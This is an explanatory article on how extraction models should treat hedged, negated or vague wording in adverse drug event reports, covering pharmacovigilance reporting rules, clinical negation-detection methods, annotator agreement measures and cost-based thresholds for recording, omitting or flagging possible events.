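# How an extraction model should handle ambiguous source text when omissions are costly

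## The task, and why a missed event usually costs more than a false alarm

An extraction model turns free text into entries in a structured record. It reads a doctor's few lines or a patient's email and fills in database fields such as age, drug, event and date. One of its more demanding uses is in pharmacovigilance, the monitoring of medicines for harmful effects, largely through reports of suspected cases. Trials before approval cannot fully describe a medicine's risks, so regulators and drug companies keep collecting reports for as long as the medicine is on sale. *Artificial intelligence in pharmacovigilance* (2025), published by CIOMS, a Geneva-based council of medical science organisations, traces the system to the thalidomide disaster of the late 1950s and early 1960s, after which the World Health Organization set up a programme in 1968 for sharing individual cases between countries.

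The unit of that system is the case report, in full the individual case safety report, which is the standard record of one patient's suspected reaction. The people whose words end up in case reports seldom write with a database in mind. Take an invented but ordinary note:

> 72F, on drug A since March, drug B added last wk. LFTs 3x normal today, ?drug vs viral. Rash last yr with penicillin. Denies jaundice. Husband says she 'wasn't right' Tuesday.

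A drug safety team would want most of this in the record, and hardly any of it is free of doubt.

| Words in the note | Entry the team would want | What is doubtful |
|---|---|---|
| "72F" | Patient: woman, aged 72 | Nothing |
| "on drug A since March, drug B added last wk" | Two medicines with start dates | The exact dates; which medicine the doctor suspects |
| "LFTs 3x normal today" | Event: abnormal liver function tests, with the result | Which of the several blood measurements was high |
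| "?drug vs viral" | A suspected drug cause, with viral infection as an alternative | Whether a drug is to blame, and if so which |
| "Rash last yr with penicillin" | Medical history: an earlier reaction | Whether penicillin caused the rash or merely coincided with it |
| "Denies jaundice" | No event; a negative finding for the written summary | Little, provided the model takes account of "denies" |
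| "Husband says she 'wasn't right' Tuesday" | Possibly an event, possibly the start of the liver trouble | What was wrong, and whether she was already taking drug B |

The doctor knows from the laboratory value that the liver result is abnormal, and the question mark applies only to the cause. If a model applies the question mark to the whole sentence and leaves the result out as "uncertain", the extraction loses the one solid finding in the note.

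### From receipt to the search for signals

A case begins when information reaches a company or a regulator. It may come directly from a doctor or patient, from a journal article, from a comment on a company's website, or from a support programme in which nurses talk to patients. The later steps are broadly similar across countries because many regulators work from a common guideline of the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which regulators and the drug industry agree on standards. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published its edition of the guideline, *E2D(R1) Postapproval Safety Data*, in March 2026.

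Whoever receives the information should keep the reporter's wording and pass it on unfiltered. Someone then checks the case against four minimum criteria: an identifiable patient, an identifiable reporter, at least one suspected reaction and at least one suspected product. Some countries also accept other observations in place of the reaction, such as an overdose that did no harm. The criteria are easy to meet. "Identifiable" means only that there is evidence of a real person. An age or a sex is enough for the patient, so the first three characters of the note are sufficient. A professional qualification is enough for the reporter. The note has no signature, but the email or form that brought it would normally show that a doctor wrote it. An abnormal laboratory finding counts as an event, so it meets the reaction criterion, and "?drug" makes both medicines suspected products.

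Day zero is the day on which anyone working for the company, including a contractor, has enough information to see that a case meets the criteria. If the event is serious and unexpected, the company has at most 15 calendar days from then to submit the report. An event is serious if it caused death, danger to life, a hospital stay, lasting disability or a birth defect, or was of comparable medical importance. It is unexpected if the product's labelling does not include it, or describes something different in nature or severity. Other cases follow national timetables, which may be slower.

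Meanwhile, staff fill in the fields of an international electronic format and write a narrative, a self-contained medical account of what happened to the patient. A medical reviewer considers whether the evidence supports a diagnosis, whether there were other possible causes, and what information is still missing. The company asks the reporter for the missing information. It also checks for duplicate reports, since a patient and her doctor may both have written in.

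The finished report goes into a safety database, which can be very large. The one used in *The Need for Guardrails with Large Language Models in Medical Safety-Critical Settings* (Hakim, Painter and colleagues, 2024) belongs to the drug company GSK and holds more than four million cases from over two decades. Analysts search such databases for signals, which are hints that a medicine may be causing a harm that nobody had yet connected with it. They look for a drug and an event that appear together more often than expected from the rest of the database. Clinicians also have to examine the reports before anyone draws a conclusion because, as Hakim and colleagues point out, reports do not arrive at random and many are incomplete or wrong.

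An extraction model sits near the start of this chain. The people further along work mainly from the record it has produced.

### Incomplete reports and uncertain causes

The governing texts are changing. ICH adopted its revised guideline, E2D(R1), in September 2025. FDA's edition contains recommendations, while the binding US requirements are in federal regulations, mainly 21 CFR 314.80 for drugs and 600.80 for biological products. In Europe, the revision took effect on 18 March 2026, and companies had until 18 September to adapt, according to the European Medicines Agency's *EU implementation strategy of ICH E2D(R1) Guideline* (2026). Where the guideline leaves a point to regional requirements, European companies refer to Module VI of the EU's good pharmacovigilance practices, which covers case reports.

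Module VI is due for revision, with public consultation scheduled for the last quarter of 2026, according to the European Medicines Agency presentation *Update on the EU-Good Pharmacovigilance Practices (EU-GVP)* (Bahri, 2025). On its *Good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP)* page, the agency tells companies to apply the new ICH definitions in the meantime, so they have to read the old module alongside the new guideline.

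An adverse event is any harmful occurrence in a patient who has taken a medicine, whether or not the medicine caused it. A reaction is an event for which a causal link is at least a reasonable possibility. When a doctor or patient reports an event spontaneously, FDA assumes they suspect the medicine, so the event counts as a reaction "even if the relationship is unknown or unstated". The event in the doctor's note therefore qualifies with "?drug", and would qualify even if the note didn't mention a cause. The phrase "vs viral" gives the medical reviewer another possible cause to weigh, but doesn't withdraw the suspicion.

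The threshold is set at suspicion because a single case rarely shows what caused the event. Nobody at the bedside can tell whether drug A, drug B or a virus raised this woman's liver tests. Comparing her with other patients who took the same drugs might show the cause, but those cases would never be collected if every reporter waited for proof.

An extraction model should therefore not try to decide what caused an event, a task it would not do very well anyway. *Large Language Models in Adverse Drug Reaction Detection and Pharmacovigilance* (Kim, Oh and Jeong, 2026) reviews 83 studies of large language models, the general-purpose text systems behind products such as ChatGPT. In the largest group, 26 studies of clinical notes and similar hospital records, the models were consistently better at detecting drugs and events than at attributing events to drugs. A model that leaves out the liver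 result because a virus looks like a likelier cause is attempting the harder task, which the reporting rules do not require at this stage.

The presumption of suspicion has limits. Reports from organised programmes, such as patient support schemes or studies that collect their own data, need an assessment of cause, and the company submits them only if it or the reporter sees a reasonable possibility that the drug caused the event. If a journal article states outright that a drug was not associated with an event, the company should not report it. A company that searches existing hospital records for a study generally does not file individual reports on the events it finds there, unless local requirements differ. The same note could therefore require a report if a doctor sends it to the manufacturer, but not if a researcher finds it in hospital records.

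Incomplete cases are treated differently from cases with an uncertain cause. A case that lacks one of the four criteria is not ready for submission, but FDA expects the company to use due diligence in collecting the missing element, asking the reporter specific questions and recording each attempt. Cases that are both serious and unexpected take priority. The Czech medicines regulator, SÚKL, gives "he felt ill", with no reaction specified, as an example of an invalid report under Module VI. The husband's remark, "wasn't right", is very similar and could not support a case report by itself. The liver result in the note does support one, and the remark is a reason to phone the doctor and ask what happened on Tuesday. If the trouble began before the first dose of drug B, suspicion shifts towards drug A or the virus.

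Some of the guideline's default rules also favour reporting. A company unsure whether an event counts as expected should treat it as unexpected. A company that cannot tell whether a journal article concerns its own product or a competitor's version should presume the product is its own. But under the same guideline, staff should avoid inferences and imputations, so they may not fill gaps in a report by guessing. An extraction model can follow both instructions by keeping the source's uncertain wording without resolving the uncertainty.

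### Counting the errors

An omission is an event that the source text supports but the model neither records nor flags, as would happen if it left out the liver result. A false alarm is an event that the model records as present although the text does not support it, as would happen if it missed the word "denies" and recorded jaundice. A model that attributes last year's rash to drug B instead of penicillin makes both errors at once, because it records a false reaction to drug B and omits the reaction to penicillin.

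Hakim and colleagues built a check for such slips into a system that turned Japanese case reports into English narratives. The check compares the drug names in the original with those in the output, and if a name appears in only one of them, the report is pulled from routine processing for correction. Because the check relies on dictionaries, it can miss a slightly misspelt name.

A model may also abstain, meaning that it declines to decide. Whether that is safe depends on what happens to the passage afterwards. A flag visibly marks the passage and sends it to a human reviewer with the reason for doubt. Another of Hakim and colleagues' checks scores how far a new document differs from case reports the model has already seen, and the operator can use the score either to discard odd documents automatically or to flag them. If an odd document is a genuine report in an unusual format, discarding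 it automatically loses the whole case, when a reviewer could have checked it in a few minutes.

The usual measures are easiest to see with numbers. Suppose a model reads 1,000 passages, of which 100 contain a real event.

| What the model did | Real event | No event | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded an event | 80 | 10 (false alarms) | 90 |
| Flagged the passage | 15 | 95 | 110 |
| Neither | 5 (omissions) | 795 | 800 |
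| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Recall, or sensitivity, is the share of true events that the model found and recorded, here 80 of 100, or 80%. Adding the 15 true events it flagged gives a capture rate of 95%, and the omission rate is the remaining 5%. Precision, or positive predictive value, is the share of recorded events that are real, here 80 of 90, or about 89%. Counting the flagged passages too lowers this share to 95 of 200, or 47.5%. The 95 flags that turn out not to be true events are not false alarms, because the model did not record an event, but each requires a review.

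Overall accuracy is a poor measure with numbers like these, because a model that never recorded or flagged anything would be right on 900 of every 1,000 passages but miss every event.

### What becomes of each mistake

A reviewer who checks the false entry for jaundice against the case finds "Denies jaundice" and deletes the entry. This takes a few minutes, and the reviewer knows what to look for because the entry names the event.

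If the model leaves out the liver result, the medical reviewer sees only an elderly woman on two medicines with an old penicillin rash, and has no reason to ask about her liver. The company sends no follow-up questions and files no report, and the analyst who later counts liver problems with drug B is missing a case. One missing case hardly matters for a common event, but it can matter a good deal for a rare one. If the analyst's screening rule requires three reports before anyone investigates, and only three patients' doctors have written in, losing one report delays the investigation until a fourth patient is harmed. The company may also have a legal problem, because day zero depends on what its staff and contractors had in hand. On a plain reading, the clock may already be running on a case that the software missed. Illustrative penalties might be 100 for a missed event, 5 for a false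 alarm and 1 for a human review.

Not every omission is permanent. The patient may report the same event herself, or an auditor who rereads a sample of notes could find it in the original text, which should still be on file. But this requires either a second report or someone checking the note when nothing in the record suggests a need to.

The most practical limit on this ranking is reviewers' time. In the studies of drug interactions and safety signals that Kim and colleagues reviewed, high sensitivity often came with low specificity, so the models also raised many false alarms. In one of those studies, ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude frequently reported drug interactions that were absent from the reference standard. Checking for interactions differs from extracting events from a note, so the result transfers only loosely, but false alarms burden reviewers in both tasks, and tired reviewers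 also miss things.

A false alarm does little harm only if somebody catches it. Hakim and colleagues give the example of a model that adds liver failure to a case whose source never mentions it, which could start a false safety concern and draw staff away from real ones. The jaundice entry could do similar harm on a smaller scale. Jaundice with raised liver tests points to a much graver injury than raised tests alone, so the false entry might cause a routine case to be treated as urgent.

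For some uses of extracted data, a false alarm does more harm than a missed event. A researcher selecting patients with definite liver injury from a large archive can miss some of them and still have enough. Including patients who never had the injury is worse, because they dilute the group and no reviewer may ever read their notes individually. Similarly, a false entry for penicillin allergy in a patient's medical record can lead doctors to avoid a useful antibiotic for years.

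## Sorting and labelling ambiguous passages

Some of the awkward phrases in the doctor's note need no human reviewer if the model labels them correctly. "Denies jaundice", for example, is a plain statement in medical shorthand. But only the doctor or the family can clarify the husband's "wasn't right". It therefore helps to sort doubtful passages by what would settle them. In the working classification below, an asterisk marks an invented line that is not in the note.

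| Type | Example | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Hedged statement | "?drug vs viral" | Record the liver result as present and both causes as suspected |
| Negation | "Denies jaundice" | Record jaundice as absent |
| Past history | "Rash last yr with penicillin" | Enter under medical history, with the drug |
| Another person's condition | "Sister had hepatitis on drug A"* | Keep out of this patient's events; flag as a possible second case |
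| Vague wording | "wasn't right" | Keep the words, flag them and ask the reporter |
| Missing or competing drugs | "on drug A since March, drug B added last wk" | List both as suspects; if the text names no drug, flag and ask |
| Contradiction within the document | "Denies jaundice", then "eyes yellow on exam"* | Record both statements and flag the conflict |
| Garbled text | "new r sh on arns", from a poor scan* | Check the original image; flag if it is still unreadable |

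The model should do more than exclude the sister's hepatitis. It may qualify as a separate case report, since the line gives a patient, a reaction and a drug, and the doctor is the reporter. A mention of a relative doesn't always mean that the relative was ill. The remark about Tuesday came from the husband, but the person who "wasn't right" is the patient.

### What the doubt is about

A hedge is usually deliberate. Doctors hedge to document their uncertainty and to avoid closing a diagnosis too early, according to *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026), which compares AI-drafted notes with the final versions. A model that removes the hedge or drops the hedged finding loses something the doctor meant to say.

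The question mark in the note concerns only the cause of the liver result, so the model can record the event as present and copy out the suspected causes without a flag. If the note read "LFTs not back yet, ?hepatitis", the event itself would be in doubt, and the model should flag it so that someone can find out whether anything happened.

A diagnosis can be both an event and an explanation. If the doctor had written "LFTs 3x normal, ?hepatitis", hepatitis would explain the blood result and also be a harm worth recording. The model should then make two entries, marking the blood result as present and hepatitis as possible.

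A model can be uncertain about text that is clear to a qualified reader. Any doctor knows that LFTs are liver function tests, so a model that is unsure of the abbreviation lacks knowledge that a dictionary, a better model or a trained reviewer can supply. None of these can resolve "wasn't right", because the text doesn't say what was wrong. Machine-learning researchers call the first kind of uncertainty epistemic and the second aleatoric. Both can produce the same low confidence score. A practical way to tell them apart is to show the passage to several qualified people separately. If they agree on what it means, the problem is in the model.

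Even compiling a list of hedging phrases requires judgement. *Modeling Clinical Uncertainty in Radiology Reports* (2025) used a language model to collect 42 common ones, and left out "difficult to assess" because it describes a poor view more than a doubtful finding. A drug safety team would want to keep that phrase, since something the radiologist could not see may still be there.

### From word lists to assertion classes

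Programs have been reading this kind of shorthand for a quarter of a century. Chapman, Bridewell and colleagues (2001), in *A Simple Algorithm for Identifying Negated Findings and Diseases in Discharge Summaries*, introduced NegEx, which works through a hospital report as follows:

1. Split the report into sentences and remove all punctuation.
2. Find the diseases and findings in each sentence by matching its words against a medical vocabulary.
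3. Set aside phrases that only look like negations, such as "gram negative" or "not certain if".
4. Look for a negation phrase, such as "denies" or "no evidence of", with at most five words between it and a finding that follows.
5. Look for a phrase such as "unlikely" within the same distance after a finding.
6. Mark the findings caught in steps 4 and 5 as negated, and leave the others alone.

In a test on 1,235 findings and diseases, NegEx caught 77.8% of those that physicians had judged absent. A drug safety team would worry more about the opposite mistake, negating a finding that is present, because the finding then disappears from the record. Physicians judged about 15% of the terms that NegEx negated to be present or ambiguous. Sixteen of these errors came from one word, "versus", which the developers had put on the negation list. If our doctor had written "drug versus viral hepatitis",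 NegEx would have deleted any question mark and then marked the hepatitis as absent. Chapman and colleagues recognised that "versus" expresses uncertainty and that NegEx, which could only mark a finding as absent or not absent, had no label for uncertainty.

*ConText* (Chapman, Chu and Dowling, 2007) extended the method to cover when a finding occurred and whom it concerns. By default, every finding is affirmed, recent and about the patient. The program moves through the sentence from one trigger term to the next, skipping false triggers such as "no increase". A trigger's scope normally runs to the end of the sentence, but a termination term such as "but" or "presenting" cuts it short. Each finding within the scope takes the trigger's value. "Denies" changes affirmed to negated, "history" changes recent to historical, and "mother" changes the patient to someone else. Other triggers identify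 hypothetical events, as in "return if she develops fever".

These defaults suit a task where omissions do serious harm. If the program misses a trigger, it leaves an extra finding in the record, which is a false alarm. It hides a real finding only when a trigger fires wrongly or its scope extends too far.

Among 1,620 conditions in 90 emergency department reports, ConText found 97% of the negated ones, 67% of the historical ones and four of the eight that belonged to other people. About a quarter of the conditions it labelled historical were in fact recent, an error that could cause a current reaction to be recorded as medical history. ConText would probably have made the opposite error with the penicillin rash and labelled it recent, because the published time patterns require a numeral or a phrase such as "since last year" and would not match "last yr". Other errors came from forcing a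 yes or no onto text that supports neither. For example, ConText marked fever as negated in "patient does not know if she has a fever".

Researchers needed text with the right answers marked to build and compare such programs. *The BioScope corpus* (Vincze, Szarvas and colleagues, 2008) supplied more than 20,000 sentences from radiology reports, biology papers and abstracts. Linguists marked every cue of negation or speculation and its scope, which is the stretch of words it governs. They kept cues as short as possible and scopes as long as possible. In "Mild bladder wall thickening raises the question of cystitis", the cue is "raises the question of" and its scope ends with "cystitis". The thickening is outside the scope, so it remains a plain finding, like the liver result in the doctor's note.

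The corpus is a limited guide to doctors' notes. The linguists did not mark questions that contained no speculative wording, although a bare question mark is one of the most common hedges in medical shorthand. Cues also change meaning between kinds of text. The word "or" signalled speculation in 98% of its uses in the radiology reports but only 9% in the abstracts. Vincze and colleagues advise anyone extracting facts to discard negated and speculative statements or present them separately. Discarding them may suit a biologist collecting established results, but in pharmacovigilance it would omit every hedged event.

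The 2010 i2b2/VA task, a public contest for clinical language software, dropped cues and scopes and required one label per medical problem. *BRIDGE* (2025), a benchmark that tests language models on the same task, lists the task's six classes. The shares in the table come from *Beyond Negation Detection* (Kocaman, Gul and colleagues, 2025), which counted the 12,592 problems in the contest's test set.

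| Class | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Present | "LFTs 3x normal today" | 68% |
| Absent | "Denies jaundice" | 21% |
| Possible | "?viral hepatitis" | 5% |
| Hypothetical | "Return if she develops a rash" | 4% |
| Conditional | "Short of breath on climbing stairs" | 1% |
| Not associated with the patient | "Mother had a heart attack" | 1% |

Past history has no separate class. *ClinicalBench* (Stinard, 2026) adds one, which would fit the penicillin rash. A single label also cannot express two things at once. *A context-blocks model for identifying clinical relationships in patient records* reproduces a sentence reporting that a man denied chest pain, shortness of breath and "dyspnea on exertion". The first two are labelled absent, but the dyspnea on exertion is labelled conditional, so the denial is lost. ConText avoids this problem by using separate values for negation, time and person.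 Neither scheme has a field for the suspected cause, so a drug safety team has to add one.

### How language models handle possible events

Kocaman and colleagues tested several systems on the i2b2 classes. GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from 2024, scored 0.901 overall but 0.692 on "possible". Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, scored 0.962 overall and 0.759 on "possible" after training on the contest's examples. All the researchers work for John Snow Labs, a company that sells software of this kind, and they tested on only one dataset. Still, their own best systems also did worse on "possible" than overall. This weakness has little effect on the overall score because the class is so small. A model that labelled every "possible" problem as "present" would lose only about five points of accuracy.

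*Possible or Definite?* (2026) reports a similar problem when models rewrite clinical text. The models' output was fluent and stayed close to the facts of the source, but it changed how certain a condition sounded. Explicit instructions to preserve the uncertainty did not fully prevent this. For an extraction model, the change is most dangerous when "possible" becomes "absent", because the event is then omitted without a flag.

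Correct labels are also useless if no later step uses them. Stinard built a system that answers questions about patients from their hospital records and stored an assertion label with every fact. The labels alone did not improve overall accuracy. Accuracy improved when the system also adapted its search to the type of question, for instance by retrieving resolved conditions for a question about the past.

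### When annotators disagree

All these scores depend on reference labels, which may be wrong. Stinard, an emergency physician, audited 120 *ClinicalBench* questions and found defects in 56% of the automatically generated answers. Eight reference answers in the benchmark listed a disease from the family history section as the patient's own.

Human readers mostly err by overlooking things. The physician who labelled the emergency reports for ConText compared the first set of labels with a program's output and then added 82 conditions, about 5% of the final total. The physician probably missed more, since the comparison could reveal only conditions the program had found.

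Asking two or more people to label the same text exposes such slips, and it also shows where the text is hard. The two linguists who first annotated BioScope's radiology reports reached 91% agreement on negation cues but 84% on speculation cues. Raw percentages can mislead, however, because two people who label at random will sometimes agree. Kappa, written κ, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

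A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Two of the reviewers for Kim and colleagues' survey rated the quality of its 83 studies. They agreed on 90.4% of 581 judgements, with a κ of 0.837. These figures imply that they would have agreed about 41% of the time by chance.

The correction for chance agreement matters most when events are rare. Suppose two annotators read 100 passages and each marks five as containing an event, but they agree on only two of those. They also agree that 92 passages contain no event, so their raw agreement is 94%. Chance agreement is 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95, or 90.5%, so κ is only about 0.37. The low κ is justified because the annotators disagree on six of the eight passages that at least one of them marked.

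Cohen's κ compares two sets of labels, and Fleiss's κ compares labels from three or more raters. *Large Language Models for World Health Organization–Uppsala Monitoring Centre Drug–Adverse Event Causality* (Ha, Kim and colleagues, 2026), the most relevant recent study for drug safety, uses both. It took 55 cases, containing 337 drug–event pairs, from FDA's database of adverse event reports. Three experts independently graded each pair on the WHO-UMC scale, a widely used scheme for judging whether a drug caused an event. The scale's main grades are "certain", "probable", "possible" and "unlikely", and it has two more categories for cases that nobody can yet classify or assess.

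The three experts agreed more after they discussed how to read the criteria. In a first pilot of five other cases, they missed the study's target, a Fleiss κ of at least 0.50 with no pair on which all three chose different grades. After the discussion, κ was 0.641 on five new cases and 0.762 on the final 337 judgements. The rise may be partly due to the different cases, but it suggests that some of the early disagreement came from the instructions rather than the reports.

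Four models from OpenAI and Google then judged the same pairs, using six prompt styles with five runs each. Their agreement with the experts' verdict ranged from a Cohen's κ of 0.368 to 0.641, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest. The best setup matched the experts on about 80% of judgements overall, but on only 28% of the pairs that the experts had called "possible". It labelled 41% of those "unlikely" and 32% "probable". Its five runs still agreed closely with one another (κ = 0.915), so a consistent answer did not indicate that a case was clear.

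The "possible" grade is meant for incomplete information and competing explanations, as in "?drug vs viral". Ha and colleagues propose that experts should carefully review the cases a model calls "possible", but their own figures show that this would not be enough. Over the five runs, the models made 195 judgements on pairs that the experts had graded "possible". Only 54 of those judgements were "possible", while 79 were "unlikely" and would escape such a review. The models also had an easier reading task than an extraction model does, because they worked from tidy fields rather than notes. However, the sample deliberately included many patients taking a large number of drugs, whose cases are harder to judge than most.

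### Majority vote, adjudication or all the votes

Disagreement between annotators is evidence that a passage is ambiguous, but the team has to rule out other explanations first. If an annotator rereads the passage and changes the label, the original label was a mistake. If a clearer rule settles the disagreement, the instructions were unclear. If careful annotators who understand the rules still disagree, the text is probably ambiguous, and the team should record that.

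A majority vote discards disagreement between annotators. Ha and colleagues took the grade that most experts chose and called in a fourth expert when there was no majority. This is a reasonable way to score a model, but it gives a two-to-one vote the same label as a unanimous one. Suppose one annotator in three reads "wasn't right" as an adverse event. The majority label is "no event", and a model trained or tested on that label would be rewarded for ignoring the remark. If a missed event is weighted at 100 and a review at 1, one vote in three is ample reason to have someone review the passage.

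Adjudication, in which a senior person decides the disputed cases, can do better than counting votes because the adjudicator can be right when the majority is wrong. In BioScope, the linguist who wrote the guidelines settled every difference between the two annotators and revised the rules as new problems came up. This made the labels consistent, but the final labels don't show which cases were disputed. In the NegEx study, Chapman and colleagues instead labelled a finding ambiguous if two physicians disagreed about whether it was present, which happened only once in 200 sentences.

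The remaining option is to keep every annotator's label, so that the record shows, for example, two votes for "no event" and one for "event". This preserves the most information and lets a model learn from disagreement. It also takes more work, because several people have to read each passage, and three votes give only a rough idea of how a larger group would split. A safety database also needs a single value in each field. When omissions are a serious problem, it makes sense to keep all the original labels, have an adjudicator choose the value for the record, and flag any passage where a careful annotator still sees an event that the others do not.

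### A labelling instruction

An instruction for annotators, which can also serve as the specification for a model, might read:

1. Copy the exact words of every passage that may describe harm to a patient.
2. Mark the event as present, absent, possible, hypothetical or unclear. Use "possible" when the writer expresses doubt, and "unclear" when a careful reader cannot tell what the writer meant. Look up unfamiliar abbreviations before choosing "unclear".
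3. Mark when it happened and to whom. Note separately who reported it.
4. List every drug or other cause that the writer connects with the event, without choosing between them. Doubt about the cause must not change the event's label.
5. State the action. For a flag, write the question that would settle the doubt.
6. Work alone, and leave the original label in place if a colleague disagrees.

Applied to the note, it gives:

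| Words | Event | When and who | Cause as written | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "LFTs 3x normal today" | Present | Today; patient | A drug (A or B not specified) or a virus | Record the result, with both drugs as suspects |
| "Rash last yr with penicillin" | Present | Last year; patient | Penicillin, by implication | Record in medical history |
| "Denies jaundice" | Absent | Now; patient | None | Record as a negative finding |
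| "'wasn't right' Tuesday" | Unclear | Tuesday; patient, reported by husband | None | Flag: what happened, and had she started drug B? |

Annotators may still disagree about the last row. One might choose "present" because the husband evidently noticed something, while another might keep "unclear". As long as the flag stays in place, either label leads to the same phone call to the doctor.

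## Setting the costs and deriving the thresholds

Whether the husband's remark deserves a reviewer's time depends on how likely it is to describe a real event and how much harm each mistake would do, so labeling it "unclear" isn't enough to decide. The illustrative costs are 100 for a missed event, 5 for a false alarm and 1 for a human review. We can use these costs to work out when a model should record an event, leave it out or flag it for review.

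### The choice without a reviewer

Suppose that nobody is available to check anything, so the model has to either record an event or leave it out. Let p be the probability that the event is real, FN the cost of a missed event (a false negative) and FP the cost of a false alarm (a false positive). Correct decisions cost nothing. Leaving the event out is a mistake only if the event is real, so it costs p × FN on average. Recording it is a mistake only if the event is not real, so that costs (1 − p) × FP on average. Recording is the cheaper choice when

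p > FP / (FP + FN) = 5 / (5 + 100) ≈ 0.048

The model should therefore record an event that has a 5% chance of being real. Twenty such entries would contain, on average, one real event and 19 false alarms, at a cost of 95, while leaving out all 20 would cost 100.

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derived this threshold from the principle of choosing the action with the lowest expected cost, even if that means acting on the less probable possibility. For example, a bank may reasonably refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate. Standard learning methods are designed to maximize accuracy, which amounts to a threshold of 0.5. A model with that threshold would leave out an event with a probability of 0.4, at an expected cost of 40, compared with 3 for recording it.

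Elkan points out that multiplying every cost by the same positive number changes no decision, so a team can measure costs in money, hours or severity of harm. But it has to measure them all from the same starting point. Elkan found a mistake in a practice dataset on German bank loans, which listed a cost of 1 for refusing a customer who would have repaid, 0 for refusing one who would have defaulted, and 5 for making a bad loan. A refused loan leaves the bank with the same money in either case. The 1 was profit the bank had failed to make, while the 5 was money it had lost. A drug safety team would make a similar mistake if it assigned a cost of 100 to every missed event and also credited 100 for every event found. This would count the difference between finding and missing an event twice, and lower the threshold from 0.048 to 0.024.

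### The choice with a reviewer

A review costs 1 whether or not the event is real, provided that the reviewer always gets the answer right. Comparing the other two choices with a review gives two thresholds:

- Leave the event out if p × FN is less than the cost of a review, which means p below 1/100, or 0.01.
- Record it if (1 − p) × FP is less than the cost of a review, which means p above 1 − 1/5, or 0.80.
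- Flag it if p lies in between.

Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, worked out this principle for machines that read printed characters, some of them too worn to identify. *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) gave the general relation between the error rate and the rejection rate. Developers of medical software were slow to adopt the idea. Kompa, Snoek and Beam (2021), in *Second opinion needed*, noted that four of the most widely cited medical machine-learning models published since 2016 had no way to abstain.

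The best-known form of Chow's rule assigns a cost of 1 to any error and a smaller cost, c, to abstaining. The model should abstain when the probability of its most likely answer is at most 1 − c, as *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) explains. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) gives the version for errors with unequal costs, which is to abstain when the expected loss from the best available answer exceeds the cost of abstaining. The thresholds of 0.01 and 0.80 follow from that version.

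Using the simpler form would be dangerous in drug safety. If both kinds of error cost 5 and a review costs 1, the model flags only events with probabilities between 0.20 and 0.80 for review, so it omits an event with a probability of 0.10. If a missed event actually costs 100, that omission has an expected cost of 10, ten times the cost of a review.

*R-GCRED*, a framework for screening text for depression, suggests using entropy to decide when to abstain, which would give it a similar weakness. Entropy measures uncertainty and is highest at a probability of 0.5, but it is the same at 0.03 as at 0.97. The framework weighs the costs of errors only after this check, so a patient with a 3% chance of depression could pass the check as a confident case, even though a 3% chance is well worth a review at the costs used here.

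Flagging is worthwhile only if the lower threshold is below the upper one, which requires

review cost < FP × FN / (FP + FN) = 500 / 105 ≈ 4.76

This limit is the expected cost of the hardest decision, at a probability of 0.048, where recording the event and leaving it out are equally bad. If a review costs more than that, the model should go back to the single threshold. The limit is always lower than the cost of the less costly error. So if a false alarm cost no more than a review, the model should never flag anything and should record every event with more than about a 1% chance of being real.

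Reviewers also make mistakes. Suppose a reviewer overlooks one in ten of the real events among the flagged passages. A flag then costs 1 + 0.1 × p × 100 on average, which raises the lower threshold only from 0.01 to 0.011 but cuts the upper one from 0.80 to 0.27. Above 0.27, the review and the events it would miss cost more than the false alarms it would prevent, so the model should record the event directly. The size of this effect will vary, because abstention can influence the person who takes over. *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction* (2025) randomly assigned clinicians to see AI predictions with or without abstention and found that abstention changed how they traded false positives against false negatives.

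### Three decisions from the note

The probabilities in this table are assumptions chosen to show how the rule works with a reliable reviewer. They concern only whether the event happened, so the doctor's doubt about its cause ("?drug vs viral") does not lower the first probability.

| Possible event | Probability | Cost of leaving out | Cost of recording | Cost of flagging | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
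| Abnormal liver tests ("LFTs 3x normal today") | 0.97 | 97 | 0.15 | 1 | Record |
| Some harm on Tuesday ("wasn't right") | 0.30 | 30 | 3.50 | 1 | Flag |
| Jaundice ("Denies jaundice") | 0.004 | 0.40 | 4.98 | 1 | Leave out |

The denial of jaundice still goes into the written summary. If a poor scan had blurred the word "Denies" and raised the probability of jaundice to 0.03, the expected cost of omitting jaundice would be 3, and the model should flag it.

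Without a reviewer, the model would record the husband's remark as an event, since 0.30 is far above 0.048. That is better than losing it, but the entry would probably be wrong, and nobody would have a reason to phone the doctor.

All of this assumes that the model's probabilities can be trusted, which a team has to check separately.

### Two thresholds on hospital charts

In *Selective prediction for extracting unstructured clinical data*, Swaminathan, Lopez and colleagues (2022) tried two thresholds on pathology reports from Stanford Hospital. One task was to find reports that confirmed a primary glioblastoma, an aggressive brain cancer. The model was a logistic regression, a simple statistical method that here calculated a probability from words and phrases of up to four words. The researchers trained it on 60% of 659 charts that people had labelled and tested it on the remaining 264.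 The model labelled a chart negative if the probability was below the lower threshold and positive if it was above the upper one. It left charts in between "undetermined", for a person to read.

The costs came from a survey that measured regret by asking how many charts people would read by hand to keep one healthy patient out of a glioblastoma dataset, and how many to avoid leaving out one patient with the disease. Seven clinicians and chart readers replied. The researchers dropped one outlier and averaged the other six responses, which gave costs of 13.5 for a false positive and 8 for a false negative, relative to 1 for an undetermined chart. They then searched for the pair of thresholds with the lowest total cost and compared the result with a single threshold.

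| Glioblastoma test charts | One threshold | Two thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Charts the model decided | 264 | 150 |
| False negatives | 10 | 4 |
| False positives | 20 | 2 |
| Sensitivity | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Specificity | 0.79 | 0.96 |
| Total cost | 350 | 173 |

Abstaining on 43% of the charts halved the total cost to 173 units, even though 114 of those units were for human reading. Most of the saving came from fewer false positives, which were the more costly error because the aim was to assemble a group of patients for research.

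A drug safety team should therefore use the same method with its own costs. For this survey's costs, the formula gives a lower threshold of 1/8, or 0.125, while the search on real charts gave 0.27. If the cost of a missed event is set to 100, the formula gives 0.01. The model could then dismiss far fewer charts on its own, so people would have to read more.

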